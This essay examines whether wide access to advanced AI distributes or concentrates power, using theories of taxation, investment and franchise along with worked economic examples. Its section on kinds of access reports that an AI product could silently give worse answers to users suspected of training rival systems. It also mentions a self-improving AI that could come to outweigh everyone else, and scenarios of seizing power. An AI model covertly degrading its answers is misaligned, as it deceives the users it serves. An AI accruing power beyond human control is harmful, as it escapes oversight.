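# Whether broad access to advanced AI distributes or concentrates power between states and private capital

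## What the question asks

Broad access to advanced AI means that most people, firms and governments can use AI close to the best that exists. People who study AI governance disagree about how this would affect the distribution of power. Some expect it to spread power, because a tool that everyone has gives nobody an advantage. Others expect power to concentrate anyway, because the same tool would let governments and companies do without the people they now depend on. In their view, those people would be in a weak position even with access to an excellent AI system.

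Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* sets out the hopeful view in full. The letter, which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg signed on August 10, 2026, is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, Zuckerberg argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, he says, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other. He applies the same reasoning to computer security and business, and concludes that people with equal tools would check one another as well as firms and governments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has voiced a related worry about a few powerful companies dominating AI, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. Both men lead companies that gain from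 wide use of AI, and the case in Meta's letter rests mostly on thought experiments.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. If machines did the work better and more cheaply, the second reason would weaken. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented. This argument does not depend on AI being scarce. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) describes a commercial version, in which a developer makes its systems widely available and still captures almost all of the economic benefit. Both arguments also concern a future that nobody has observed.

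A few writers take a position between the camps. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by a writer who works on AI safety, calls concentration a possible "default path" because AI systems keep getting larger and more expensive, but holds that voters and legislators can still choose a different one. The GeekWire column *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy* treats both forces as real and focuses on which one moves faster. That approach seems more useful, because the two mechanisms can operate at the same time. The answer then depends on their relative size and on whose position each of them changes.

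### States, owners of capital and citizens

The question involves three parties. The first is the state, meaning a government together with its officials, courts and armed forces. States differ in state capacity, which is a government's ability to collect taxes, enforce its rules and deliver services. They also differ in how much control they have over AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, notes that a state with jurisdiction over the central nodes of a global network can cut off its adversaries and gather information from what passes through. A government that rents its AI from a foreign company does not have these powers.

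Capital means productive assets other than human labour, and also the people and firms that own them. These owners have different interests in AI. Owners of compute hold the chips, data centres and electricity supply that AI models need. They earn money whichever model their customers run, and may even gain when models become free, because free models can raise demand for the machines that run them. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models and sell their use, so they want cheap compute and a good price for their models. Ordinary firms, such as banks and bakeries, buy AI as they buy software or power, and want cheap models and many suppliers.

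The supply-chain paper measured concentration at every layer of the industry on one index and found that it rises from the models towards the inputs behind them. One of those inputs is compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Stead and Hobbs, and Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, cites an estimate of more than 70% for those three plus Oracle. Some companies, such as Google and Meta, belong to two groups at once, which makes their interests harder to read. The distinction between the groups still matters, because competition could drive the price of models towards zero and ruin several developers while the owners of compute did very well. It would then be misleading to report that "private capital" had lost power.

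Citizens are the third party, as workers, taxpayers, voters, soldiers and users of AI. Brandtzaeg's *No, Zuckerberg, the Future Is Not Just for Individuals* (2026) objects that Meta's letter pictures society as billions of separate individuals, each with an assistant. The objection has force because much of citizens' leverage depends on acting together. An employer can replace one worker who leaves far more easily than it can handle a strike. Similarly, *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that a body representing many people's pooled data has bargaining power that each of them lacks alone. Giving every citizen a personal assistant does not organise them into a union, although AI might make organising one easier.

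### Power as bargaining position

Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The definition is sound, but it is hard to apply before a conflict has shown who has more power. Bargaining position is easier to judge in advance. It depends on how well a party would do without a deal, compared with how badly the other side would do.

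Suppose a government and a company are negotiating over a data centre that would yield 100 million dollars a year, to be divided between taxes and profit. If the talks fail, the company can build a smaller site abroad and earn 20 million, and the government can lease the land to someone else for 20 million. A deal is therefore worth 60 million more to the two sides combined than no deal. If they split that gain evenly, each ends up with 50 million, which is its fallback of 20 million plus half of the 60 million.

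Now a neighbouring country offers the company terms worth 40 million. The gain from a deal at home falls to 40 million, and the same even split gives the company 40 + 20 = 60 million and the government 20 + 20 = 40 million. The company is 10 million a year better off only because its alternative improved. The project and the law have not changed, and the company never builds anything abroad. The even split is an assumption, and real negotiations also depend on patience and information, but the company would still gain and the government would still lose under any fixed split that gives both sides part of the gain.

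With an even split, each party's share comes to half of the total plus half of the difference between its own fallback and the other side's:

share = total/2 + (own fallback − other side's fallback)/2

The division depends only on the difference between the fallbacks. If the government also found a tenant willing to pay 40 million for the land, the division would return to 50 and 50. A technology that improves everyone's fallback by the same amount does not change the terms of the deal.

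Broad access to AI can improve the alternatives of both sides in a negotiation. If an accountant and her employer both get the same AI system, she can more easily serve clients on her own, and her employer can do more of the accounts without her. Whether she can ask for better pay depends on whose alternative improves more, and their both having access doesn't settle that. The two camps are largely describing different sides of this comparison. Zuckerberg's lawyer example is about improving a person's own alternatives, since it gives a poor litigant a fallback that only rich ones had. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues is about how easily others could do without the person.

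An alternative also has to be usable in practice. A policy brief by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that forecasts of large productivity gains from AI assume broad access to affordable tools, which depends on competition and on users being able to switch at low cost. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, goes further, arguing that the theoretical presence of a rival product is not enough. A hospital that would need two years to move its records to another supplier has a poor fallback during that time, however many suppliers there are.

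Bargaining position and state capacity can move in opposite directions. A tax office that uses a rented AI system to find hidden income has gained capacity, but its government may also have become more dependent on the company that can switch the system off.

Power becomes more concentrated when a smaller group can decide important matters without the consent of others. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the extreme case, a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs add that nobody could meaningfully contest or reverse such an order. The world today is far from this extreme. By 80,000 Hours' count, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, the largest national economy produces at most a quarter of world output, and the largest company accounts for less than 1%.

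A shift of power between states and private capital is separate from concentration in this sense. If a large company becomes able to refuse a government's demands, power moves from the state to the company, but the number of people whose consent is needed may go up or down. Citizens might benefit from having two powers that check each other. They might also be worse off, because the state is the only one of the two they can vote out of office.

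### Four things that people call access

"Access" can mean at least four things, and Meta's letter touches on all of them. The most common is using a model through a company's service, as with the free versions that Meta promises to billions of people. The user sends requests to the model, which stays on the company's machines.

A person can also hold a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machine. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) describes one such model, Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on the day of the letter. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a home computer with a single graphics card and no internet connection. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its maker cannot easily take it back.

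Having access to a model is different from having the compute to run it at scale. A graphics card that can serve a household cannot do the work of a thousand analysts. Goodman quotes David Widder and co-authors, who argue that the computing resources needed to build new models and use existing ones at scale are scarce, expensive and concentrated, and that this undermines the claim that open models democratise AI. Meta's letter proposes an auction for users who want more compute than the free version includes. *The Future is for Everyone*, a commentary that shares the letter's title, replies that auctions favour those who can pay, and that the letter uses the same word for an assistant that plans recipes and for the capacity to discover drugs or run a company.

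Zuckerberg expects the police and the armed forces to have more compute than private citizens and so to get more intelligence out of the same models. He also concedes that a self-improving AI system running on a fraction of the world's compute could come to outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta, other developers and cloud companies build enough compute to devote most of it to people's own goals. Goodman objects that those companies would still decide how to allocate it.

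Lastly, access can mean a say in the terms, such as the price, the forbidden uses, who sees the data, and when a model is changed or withdrawn. Meta's letter gives the company's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. That limits what Zuckerberg can decide alone but gives users no say.

Someone can use an advanced AI model without controlling it. The essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* reports that Anthropic had a policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be using it to train competing AI systems. A university researcher whose work looked like that would have been paying to use one of the best models in the world, but she would not have held its weights, had a data centre to run it on, or had any say over a rule she did not know about. Anthropic reversed the policy after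 researchers criticised it, so protest had some effect, but the company could decide whether to respond.

Broad access guarantees only the first of the four. The number of people who use AI is therefore a poor guide to who holds the weights, controls compute or sets the terms, and these more directly affect what a person could do if a supplier refused to serve them.

### What states have needed from others

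States have depended on people for revenue, for service as soldiers and officials, and for voluntary compliance. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order or carry it out slowly, and states need voluntary compliance because no government can put an inspector behind every taxpayer or a police officer on every corner. Charles Tilly and other theorists have based accounts of political rights on these needs. In a simple version of this argument, 80,000 Hours says that happier and healthier people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so a government has selfish reasons to look after them.

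AI could change each dependence, sometimes in either direction. If profits from AI replaced wages as the main thing to tax, a government would depend less on its workers and more on a few companies. If software took over the work of clerks and soldiers, fewer people would be able to refuse a ruler's orders, though the software's supplier might be able to. A government would rely less on willing compliance if surveillance were cheap, but more if people could get cheap expert advice on avoiding taxes and rules.

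Each kind of evidence on the question concerns one or more of these resources, and each has a weakness. The evidence closest to an experiment concerns taxes and small changes, while much of the writing on very capable AI is argument or forecast. The usefulness of each finding therefore depends on how far it applies beyond the case it covers.

| Kind of evidence | Resources it mainly bears on | What one can learn from it | What it cannot settle |
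|---|---|---|---|
| Theories of state and market | All three | Why a ruler's dependence on a group should give that group influence | Whether it did so in a given country |
| Arguments about AI | All three | What would follow if AI replaced workers, officials or soldiers | Whether and when the premises will come true |
| Historical comparison | Revenue; soldiers and officials | How shifts of power unfolded, and under which conditions | Which of many differences from the present matter |
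| Statistics and field experiments on taxation | Revenue; compliance | How closely taxation and accountability go together and, in experiments, what a change in taxation causes | The effect of changes far larger than those studied |
| Studies of earlier technologies | Compliance; officials | Who gained when a tool became common | The effect of a tool that can replace most human work |
| Data on AI use | Revenue | Who uses AI, for what, and who earns from it | Who could refuse a deal, and at what cost |
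| Disputes between governments and AI companies | Soldiers and officials; compliance | Which threats each side had and which side gave way | What happens in general, since the cases are few and recent |
| Scenarios and probability estimates | Soldiers and officials | Which routes to a seizure of power hang together, and how likely informed people think them | The true frequency of events without precedent |

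## Theories of why rulers bargain with taxpayers, investors and soldiers

A ruler who can take what he needs has little reason to negotiate. Theories of why rulers negotiate therefore start with things that are hard to take by force, such as credit, hidden wealth and the loyalty of soldiers. For much of European history, rulers needed all three to fight wars.

### War and the concessions it forced

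*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares the rulers of early modern Europe to racketeers, who create a threat and then charge people for reducing it. In Tilly's account, these rulers built states unintentionally while trying to defeat their rivals. War took men, weapons, food and money, and collecting these from the population required tax offices, courts and police. Rulers also had to defeat or buy off the local lords who stood in the way. Much of this organisation outlasted the war that had prompted it and made the next war easier to fund. Rulers could seize a merchant's money only once but needed to borrow repeatedly, so they came to have an interest in merchants and bankers growing rich.

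Rulers also needed people to govern for them. According to Tilly, no monarch of anything larger than a small city-state could rule by armed force alone, or afford enough officials to reach every subject. Until the French Revolution, European governments relied on local notables to run the countryside, although the notables could also lead a rebellion.

Tilly used a model by the economic historian Frederic Lane to describe who profits from such an arrangement. Suppose a prince spends 50 million pounds holding off foreign enemies and controlling his subjects, and collects 75 million in taxes. Lane called the 25 million difference tribute, the prince's profit from his monopoly on force. He expected a government that citizens really controlled to keep both its costs and this profit low. A monarch would maximize the profit, and a military junta would also pay itself high wages.

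In Tilly's account, when ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers granted rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do. Allies within the elite made a large difference. The revolution against Charles I, which much of the gentry joined, changed English political institutions far more than any rebellion under the Tudors.

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly tried to explain why the same pressure of war produced such different states. On what he called the coercion-intensive path, rulers such as Russia's had few cities and little commerce to draw on, so they took men and supplies directly from the countryside. They often gave landlords more power over peasants in return for the landlords' help. On the capital-intensive path, rulers of trading centres such as Genoa hired soldiers and made agreements with merchants.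 They needed little bureaucracy, but the merchants had a large say in government.

Capitalized coercion combined coercion with capital, as in England and France. *Millennium of European State Formation*, a review essay on the book, explains that these states incorporated cities and their capital and used them productively, while others had only extracted money from them. They could both pay for large armies and recruit them at home, and this form of state eventually prevailed over the others.

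Tilly warned that his 1985 essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", and the obvious objection is that war did not strengthen every state that fought. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) note in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* that central tax revenues rose in some early modern states but stagnated or fell in others. In the working-paper version, they compiled figures for eleven major states and found support for an explanation that combines competition between states with politics and economics inside each one. These findings are a serious problem for the slogan that war makes states, but a smaller one for Tilly's 1990 book, in which the effect of war already depends on how much capital a ruler can reach and who controls it.

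The bargaining also depends on rulers needing their own population to supply the means of war. Tilly observed that many twentieth-century governments received arms from the United States or the Soviet Union. They could survive without the same effort at war-making, and their armies owed less to the population. A ruler who lives on oil revenue similarly has less need of the population's taxes.

### Why people pay taxes they could evade

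Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) assumes that rulers collect as much revenue as they can, whatever they want to spend it on. Their bargaining power is limited because they depend on others for force, wealth and political support. Even powerful rulers face transaction costs, which are the costs of negotiating a tax, measuring what people own, collecting payments and catching evaders. Rulers also differ in how much they care about the future. A ruler who expects to lose power next year may seize a herd that a secure ruler would leave to breed.

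The ruler in this theory need not be a king. *A predatory democracy* applies it to classical Athens, where politicians bargained with a poor majority. The essay argues that this bargaining pushed the city to maximise revenue as a monarch would, within limits set by transaction costs and the bargaining power of the rich.

Fear of punishment cannot explain why most people pay their taxes. Suppose a tax office inspects one taxpayer in twenty and makes the evaders it catches pay three times what they owed. Someone who owes 100 and evades has a 5% chance of paying 300, or 15 on average. If money were the only consideration, the office would have to inspect a third of all taxpayers to make paying as cheap as evading, which few governments could afford.

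Levi's answer was quasi-voluntary compliance, which *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi 2019) describes as obeying a legal requirement out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. It is only "quasi" voluntary because the law can still punish those who refuse. She argues that people who consider their government both untrustworthy and illegitimate will comply only under coercion. Those who think it trustworthy will comply as long as they believe it will make others pay too. Those who also consider it legitimate will comply without threats or that assurance.

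Levi uses the related term "contingent consent" for volunteering at a government's request, for example as a soldier. In the wars of the twentieth century, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers while French-speaking Canadians resisted, although the government was recruiting both for the same army against the same enemy. Levi attributes the difference partly to the federal government's failure to keep its promises of bilingual education, and partly to a reasonable fear that officers would give orders only in English. French speakers also believed that the constitution allowed conscription only if Canada was invaded.

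Critics often object that these theories treat politics as an exchange of taxes for services and neglect people's beliefs about who has the right to rule. Levi partly agrees, writing that she has not always given enough attention to how governments and their opponents justify themselves. With Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler, she used surveys from African countries to look for a virtuous circle, in which trustworthy government makes people more willing to comply and their compliance funds better government. They found evidence that such a circle can exist, but their data showed only whether people said they were willing to pay, not whether they actually paid.

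Other research that Levi reviews makes the exchange look less reliable. Rural people with bad services often trust their government more than people with fairly decent services do, apparently because they expect less. A government could therefore improve its services and still lose trust if expectations rose faster.

*No Taxation without Administration* models a ruler who faces no institutional limits but does not know how rich his subjects are. In the model, a tax revolt can persuade the Crown to ask for less even when the rebels have no chance of winning, because a revolt that is likely to fail is credible evidence that the tax may be too high. The poor form the base of any violent opposition, but the rich occasionally join in to benefit from the tax relief. The model implies that a Crown that knew everyone's wealth would learn less from a revolt and so have less reason to listen.

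### Taxpayers who can move or hide what they own

Some taxpayers can put pressure on a ruler without revolting. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that a government needing revenue may defer to the policy preferences of the people it taxes so that they pay more willingly. Citizens may get a better bargain the more mobile their assets are, so a merchant who can move his ships and silver to another port may have more leverage than a farmer, whose land is fixed.

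A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose a group has taxable wealth of 100 when there is no tax. At a tax rate *t*, the part that stays within the collector's reach is 100 × (1 − *t*)^*e*, where *e* measures how strongly the tax base responds. A high *e* means that people can easily move, hide or stop producing what the ruler taxes. Revenue is then

R = 100 × *t*(1 − *t*)^*e*

Raising the rate brings in more from the tax base that remains but also drives some of the base away. Revenue peaks where the two effects cancel out. Setting the derivative of revenue to zero gives (1 − *t*) − *et* = 0, so the rate that raises the most money is *t* = 1/(1 + *e*). For landowners with *e* = 0.25 this is 80%, and for merchants with *e* = 3 it is 25%.

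| | Landowners (*e* = 0.25) | Merchants (*e* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate that raises the most revenue | 80% | 25% |
| Revenue at a rate of 25% | 23.3 | 10.5 |
| Revenue at a rate of 80% | 53.5 | 0.6 |

A ruler who taxed the merchants at 80% would collect almost nothing. The merchants therefore get a low rate without asking for it and need no parliament to protect them.

The example also shows why a ruler might give such people a say in policy. Suppose he drops a war that both groups oppose, and each group values this as much as a ten-percentage-point tax cut. The wealth within reach becomes 100 × (1.1 − *t*)^*e*. If he then resets each group's tax rate to raise the most revenue, he collects about 46% more from the merchants and about 13% more from the landowners. Relative to what he already collects from each group, he gains more than three times as much from pleasing the merchants as from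 pleasing the landowners.

The landowners' extra payment is larger in absolute terms in this example, however, at about 6.8 against 4.9, because the ruler was already collecting much more from them. Mobility gives a group influence only if the ruler still collects, or hopes to collect, a substantial sum from it. A group whose wealth the ruler cannot reach can ignore him, but he has no fiscal reason to please it.

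Bates and Lien were motivated by the history of European parliaments and used standard economics to explore themes that Marxist writers had developed. Their model suggests how particular parts of the private sector can gain control over policy, so it is a theory of the limits of democracy as well as its origins. Landless labourers with no taxable wealth would gain nothing from bargaining between rulers and taxpayers. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* draws on both Levi and Bates and Lien to predict that where taxpayers have few resources to bargain with, rulers will provide few public goods, rely more on coercion and answer to nobody.

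The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis argues instead that taxing the wealthiest gave them a stake in effective government and helped create representative institutions. In her account, a state first had to be strong enough to tax its nobles. Nobles whom the king could not tax had little reason to attend the assemblies where he set taxes, so those assemblies withered. This fits poorly with the theory that rulers bargain with people because their wealth is mobile, since much of the nobles' wealth was land.

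Defenders of the bargaining theory can reply that nobles had other ways to keep their wealth from the king, including armed retainers and control of local courts. The number *e* covers all of these, so land with an army on it may be harder to tax than a merchant's warehouse. The reply works, but it makes the theory harder to test because researchers can no longer infer bargaining power from the type of asset. It also does not refute Boucoyannis's point about strong states, that a threat to withhold taxes only has value against a government that would otherwise collect them.

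### Investment as a source of power

Owners of capital can also affect a government by deciding not to invest. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that this gives business a privileged position in every market democracy. Owners and managers decide where to build, what to produce and how many people to hire. A government can forbid a firm to do something, but it usually cannot order it to invest, so it has to make investment attractive. If investment falls, unemployment rises, tax revenue drops and voters blame the government. Officials therefore have a reason to consider what businesses want even when no one lobbies them. This is the structural power of business, and firms can exercise it without coordinating, since each may cancel a factory after a tax rise only because it no longer expects the factory to be profitable.

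In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined whether a government's dependence on private investment limits its ability to redistribute income. In their model, owners divide profits between investment and their own consumption, wage earners press for higher wages, and the government chooses taxes and transfers. The government wants to redistribute income but has to consider how its taxes will affect investment. They found that this effect depends crucially on the type of tax.

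Suppose an owner can invest 50 and take out 55 a year later, a return of 10%. If the government takes 30% of all profit, her gain falls from 5 to 3.5 and her return to 7%, so some investments that were worth making no longer are. Now suppose the government instead taxes only the money she takes out to spend, also at 30%. By investing 50 she gives up only 35 of spending, because she would have paid 15 in tax if she had taken the 50 out. A year later she takes out 55, pays 16.5 in tax and keeps 38.5, which is again a return of 10% on the 35 she gave up. The government has collected money from her without making investment less attractive.

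Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that once taxes of this second kind are in place, investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners. Lindblom's constraint therefore does not apply to every tax, but it does apply while the government is still preparing the change. An owner who expects the 30% tax to start next year can spend 50 now untaxed, or invest the 50 and keep 38.5 a year later. She will probably spend, so a government that wins an election by promising such a tax may face a slump before it has raised any money.

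Their 1988 model also leaves out investment abroad. Suppose a project costs 50, earns 100, and would work equally well in two countries. A 30% tax on the gain at home leaves the owner 35, while a 10% tax abroad leaves her 45, so she builds abroad even though her own country lets her deduct the full cost. Governments have more freedom to tax profits that depend on a particular place, such as those from a mine or from access to a large domestic market.

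Critics often argue that Lindblom's theory overstates the power of business. David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American companies lost a series of political battles over consumer protection and the environment from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. If business always had a privileged position, one would not expect its success to vary so much.

Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke argued in a 2014 article on bank bailouts that structural power also varies, because it depends on what each firm could do elsewhere. In the 2008 financial crisis, large American banks accepted public capital under pressure from their government because they needed the American market. HSBC, a British bank that earned most of its money abroad, was able to stay out of its government's scheme. This version of the theory seems better than Lindblom's, and it is easier to test because researchers can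 check where a company earns its money before a dispute begins.

### The vote as a promise

Most people can't pressure rulers by moving assets or cancelling investments, but a large group of them may be able to threaten a revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that this threat led ruling elites to give the vote to people who would then tax them.

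In their model, a rich minority controls the government and a poor majority usually cannot organise against it. Now and then, for example in a recession or after a lost war, a revolt becomes possible, and the elite would lose everything in one. It could offer the poor money, but they know that nothing would force it to keep paying once the crisis is over. Economists call this a commitment problem, where a promise has little value because the person who makes it will later have an incentive to break it. Extending the vote to the majority helps because it gives them control over future taxes, and the elite would find it hard to take back.

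Suppose a successful revolt would be worth 40 to the poor over ten years, after subtracting the damage, and the elite can afford to pay them at most 10 in any one year. The poor expect payment only in years when they could revolt. They could revolt this year, so they receive 10. If they have a one in ten chance of being able to revolt in each of the next nine years, they can expect another 9. The total of 19 is less than 40, so the payments are too small to prevent a revolt. If the poor had the vote, they could tax the rich every year. Even 5 a year would bring them 50 over the ten years, so they would have no reason to risk a revolt.

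If a revolt were possible every other year on average, occasional payments would be worth 10 + 45 = 55, and the elite could keep the vote to itself. The dividing line in this example is a one-in-three chance that a revolt is possible in a given year. The model therefore implies, surprisingly, that a majority that can constantly threaten revolt may get money but no vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this helps explain imperial Germany, where a strong socialist movement won social insurance while the elite kept much of its political control.

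Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered a rival explanation in 2004 that does not require a threat of unrest. They argued that a majority within the British elite wanted a wider franchise because politicians with more voters to please would spend less on favours for small groups and more on public goods such as sanitation. Acemoglu and Robinson can point to the unrest that preceded several major reforms, but unrest and elite interest may have worked together, and only historical comparison can separate their effects.

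A deeper objection is that an elite may be able to take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) addresses this with a model in which the rich can stage a coup if they expect to gain more from ending democratic taxation than they would lose through the coup. The vote is therefore a more credible promise the harder it is to withdraw. The obstacles include habits, laws, soldiers who might disobey the plotters, and people's ability to organise against them.

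A state can still raise enough money when a majority has this control. In a separate paper, Acemoglu uses the term "consensually strong" for states in which society has significant control over the government and accepts high taxes as long as enough of the revenue goes to public goods. He suggests the term fits many rich democracies. He and Robinson later developed the idea of a balance between state and society into the concept of the "narrow corridor".

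### What the theories say to measure

The mobility of the tax base is the easiest of the relevant quantities to estimate, at least for small changes, because one can observe how much taxable income disappears when a rate goes up and who owned it. The need for soldiers and officials is harder to measure because a headcount can be misleading. A government with a million employees may depend on a few thousand whom it could not replace in time, and the key measure is how many of them would have to refuse an order for it to fail.

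The cost of collective action is what people have to spend and risk in order to act together. Everyone benefits if a protest succeeds, including those who stayed at home, so even a popular protest may attract too few people. Acting together is easier when people can communicate and trust one another, and harder when the authorities can identify organisers early. Nobody can observe this cost directly while a country is calm, since people may be quiet because they are content or because they are afraid.

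Profits from software and patents are easier to move across borders than a data centre, so the mobility of the tax base would depend on which part of the AI industry earns the money. Automation could shift the power to refuse orders from clerks and soldiers to the suppliers of the systems. Broad access to AI most directly affects how difficult collective action is, since citizens could use AI to organise and officials could use it to find the organisers.

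## The argument that AI concentrates power even when everyone can use it

Theories of why rulers bargain assume that rulers need something other people can withhold. Two works from 2025 cover what would happen if AI removed much of that need. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, which could happen without any AI system suddenly seizing power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, focuses on the incentives of governments and companies and compares advanced AI with oil.

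Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, argue that AI could replace most human labour, and that governments and firms would then need people less and so have less reason to serve them. The conclusion that broad access would not prevent this also depends on the claim that using an AI model does not make people needed again. Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss equal access to models, so this claim is an inference from their argument. Drago and Laine accept it only in part, since wide diffusion of AI is one of their remedies.

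### From replaced workers to neglected citizens

Earlier machines took over particular tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. Someone still had to decide which sums to do on a calculator. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually both choose the tasks and do them, which would leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move to. AI is also easier to expand than a workforce, because training an accountant takes years, while a company can copy a trained model for the cost of the computers that run it. A firm that kept people in these jobs could lose business to rivals that used AI.

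Some effects could come before automation. Students have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect AI to automate soon, and employers have less reason to teach it. Both may instead invest the money they would have spent on training in AI, which would hasten automation.

Drago and Laine illustrate the leverage that workers have today with the free meals and laundry that Silicon Valley companies offer their staff. Companies offer these perks because they need skilled employees who could leave for a competitor. Governments have a similar reason to provide schools, roads and reliable courts, since productive citizens pay more tax. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the revenue of the average OECD country. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether governments' income comes to resemble that of Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which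 gets 75%. They would take such a change as a sign that governments were losing their reason to invest in people.

They expect AI to weaken this incentive more than oil does. An oil industry still needs some workers, and the oil will eventually run out, so even an oil state has a long-term reason to develop other industries. Competition between states could make things worse, because a government that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind one that let them reinvest the money. The analogy depends on the evidence about oil states, which researchers disagree about.

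Rulers also do not always treat the people they need well. In Tilly's account, Russian rulers badly needed peasants' labour and responded by giving landlords more power over them. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse, so the argument applies best to countries where people can already strike, change jobs or vote, because they have more leverage to lose.

Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of warriors in chariots could fight with it, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to equip whole armies, and power became less concentrated. Cheap iron made ordinary men more useful to rulers because an iron sword needs a person to carry it. Someone who favours broad access could compare open-weight models to iron, but a cheap AI model that does a clerk's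 job makes the clerk less useful to her employer, even if she has a copy at home.

Drago and Laine also worry about a period in which a system that can do most of a skilled job costs around $20,000 a year. A company could afford to replace an employee with it, but few individuals could afford to use it for themselves. Drago and Laine favour open-weight models partly because they expect competition from them to shorten this period.

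### An economy in which everyone uses the same model

A small numerical example shows how power could become concentrated without anyone having a better model than anyone else. Take an economy with 1,000 workers (*L*) and some amount of capital (*K*), in which competition ensures that each worker and each unit of capital earns what it adds to output. Suppose first that

output = *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

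In this Cobb–Douglas production function, production requires both workers and capital. Capital receives one third of output and workers receive two thirds, however much capital there is. If capital grows from 1,000 to 9,000 units and the workforce stays the same, output rises from 1,000 to about 2,080, and total wages more than double, from 667 to about 1,387.

Now suppose that a unit of capital, such as an AI system with the computer it runs on, can do everything a worker does. Then

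output = *K* + *L*

An additional worker always adds exactly 1, so wages stay at 1 each while the income from capital grows with the number of machines.

| Production | Capital | Output | Total wages | Capital's share | Output lost if all workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K*^(1/3)*L*^(2/3) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 667 | one third | all of it |
| *K*^(1/3)*L*^(2/3) | 9,000 | 2,080 | 1,387 | one third | all of it |
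| *K* + *L* | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | one half | one half |
| *K* + *L* | 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | nine tenths | one tenth |

The last column is a better guide to workers' bargaining position than the wages are. A general strike would stop the economy completely in the first two rows, but would reduce output by a tenth in the last. Owners could probably endure that loss for longer than the strikers could go without pay.

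Everyone in this economy can use the same AI system at the same price. A machine produces 1, and competition sets its rent at 1, so a worker who rents one to start a business earns nothing extra. Even with the same technology and equal access to it, incomes depend on who owns the machines. If each of the 1,000 workers owns nine, everyone has an income of 10. If ten of them own all 9,000, those ten have incomes of 901 each and the other 990 have 1 each.

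These results depend on two strong assumptions, perfect substitution and unequal ownership, and the conclusion does not hold if either is far from true. Perfect substitution means that no task needs a person and no customer would pay extra to have a person do it.

The example also leaves out factors that could make people better or worse off. People use AI for their own benefit as well as to earn money, and a tenant who gets good legal advice for a few cents gains far more than she pays. Zuckerberg's argument about lawyers concerns gains of this kind, and the example doesn't contradict it. However, wages in the example stay at 1 only because nothing else is scarce. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Workers earning the same wage could then find food and housing too expensive.

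### The labour share in economic models

Real economies probably lie between the two formulas. Economists describe the range with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between workers and machines when their relative cost changes. It is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case and infinite when output is *K* + *L*. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI capital lowers the labour share if the elasticity between labour and AI is above 1, raises it if below 1, and leaves it unchanged at 1.

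Wages can rise even when the labour share falls. In the paper's numerical version, 10% more AI capital raises output by about 1.38% and wages by about 0.35%, so the labour share falls by about 1% of its value. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) derive the labour share at which wages would be highest. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise wages there. They also estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They still expect further falls to cause social and political problems.

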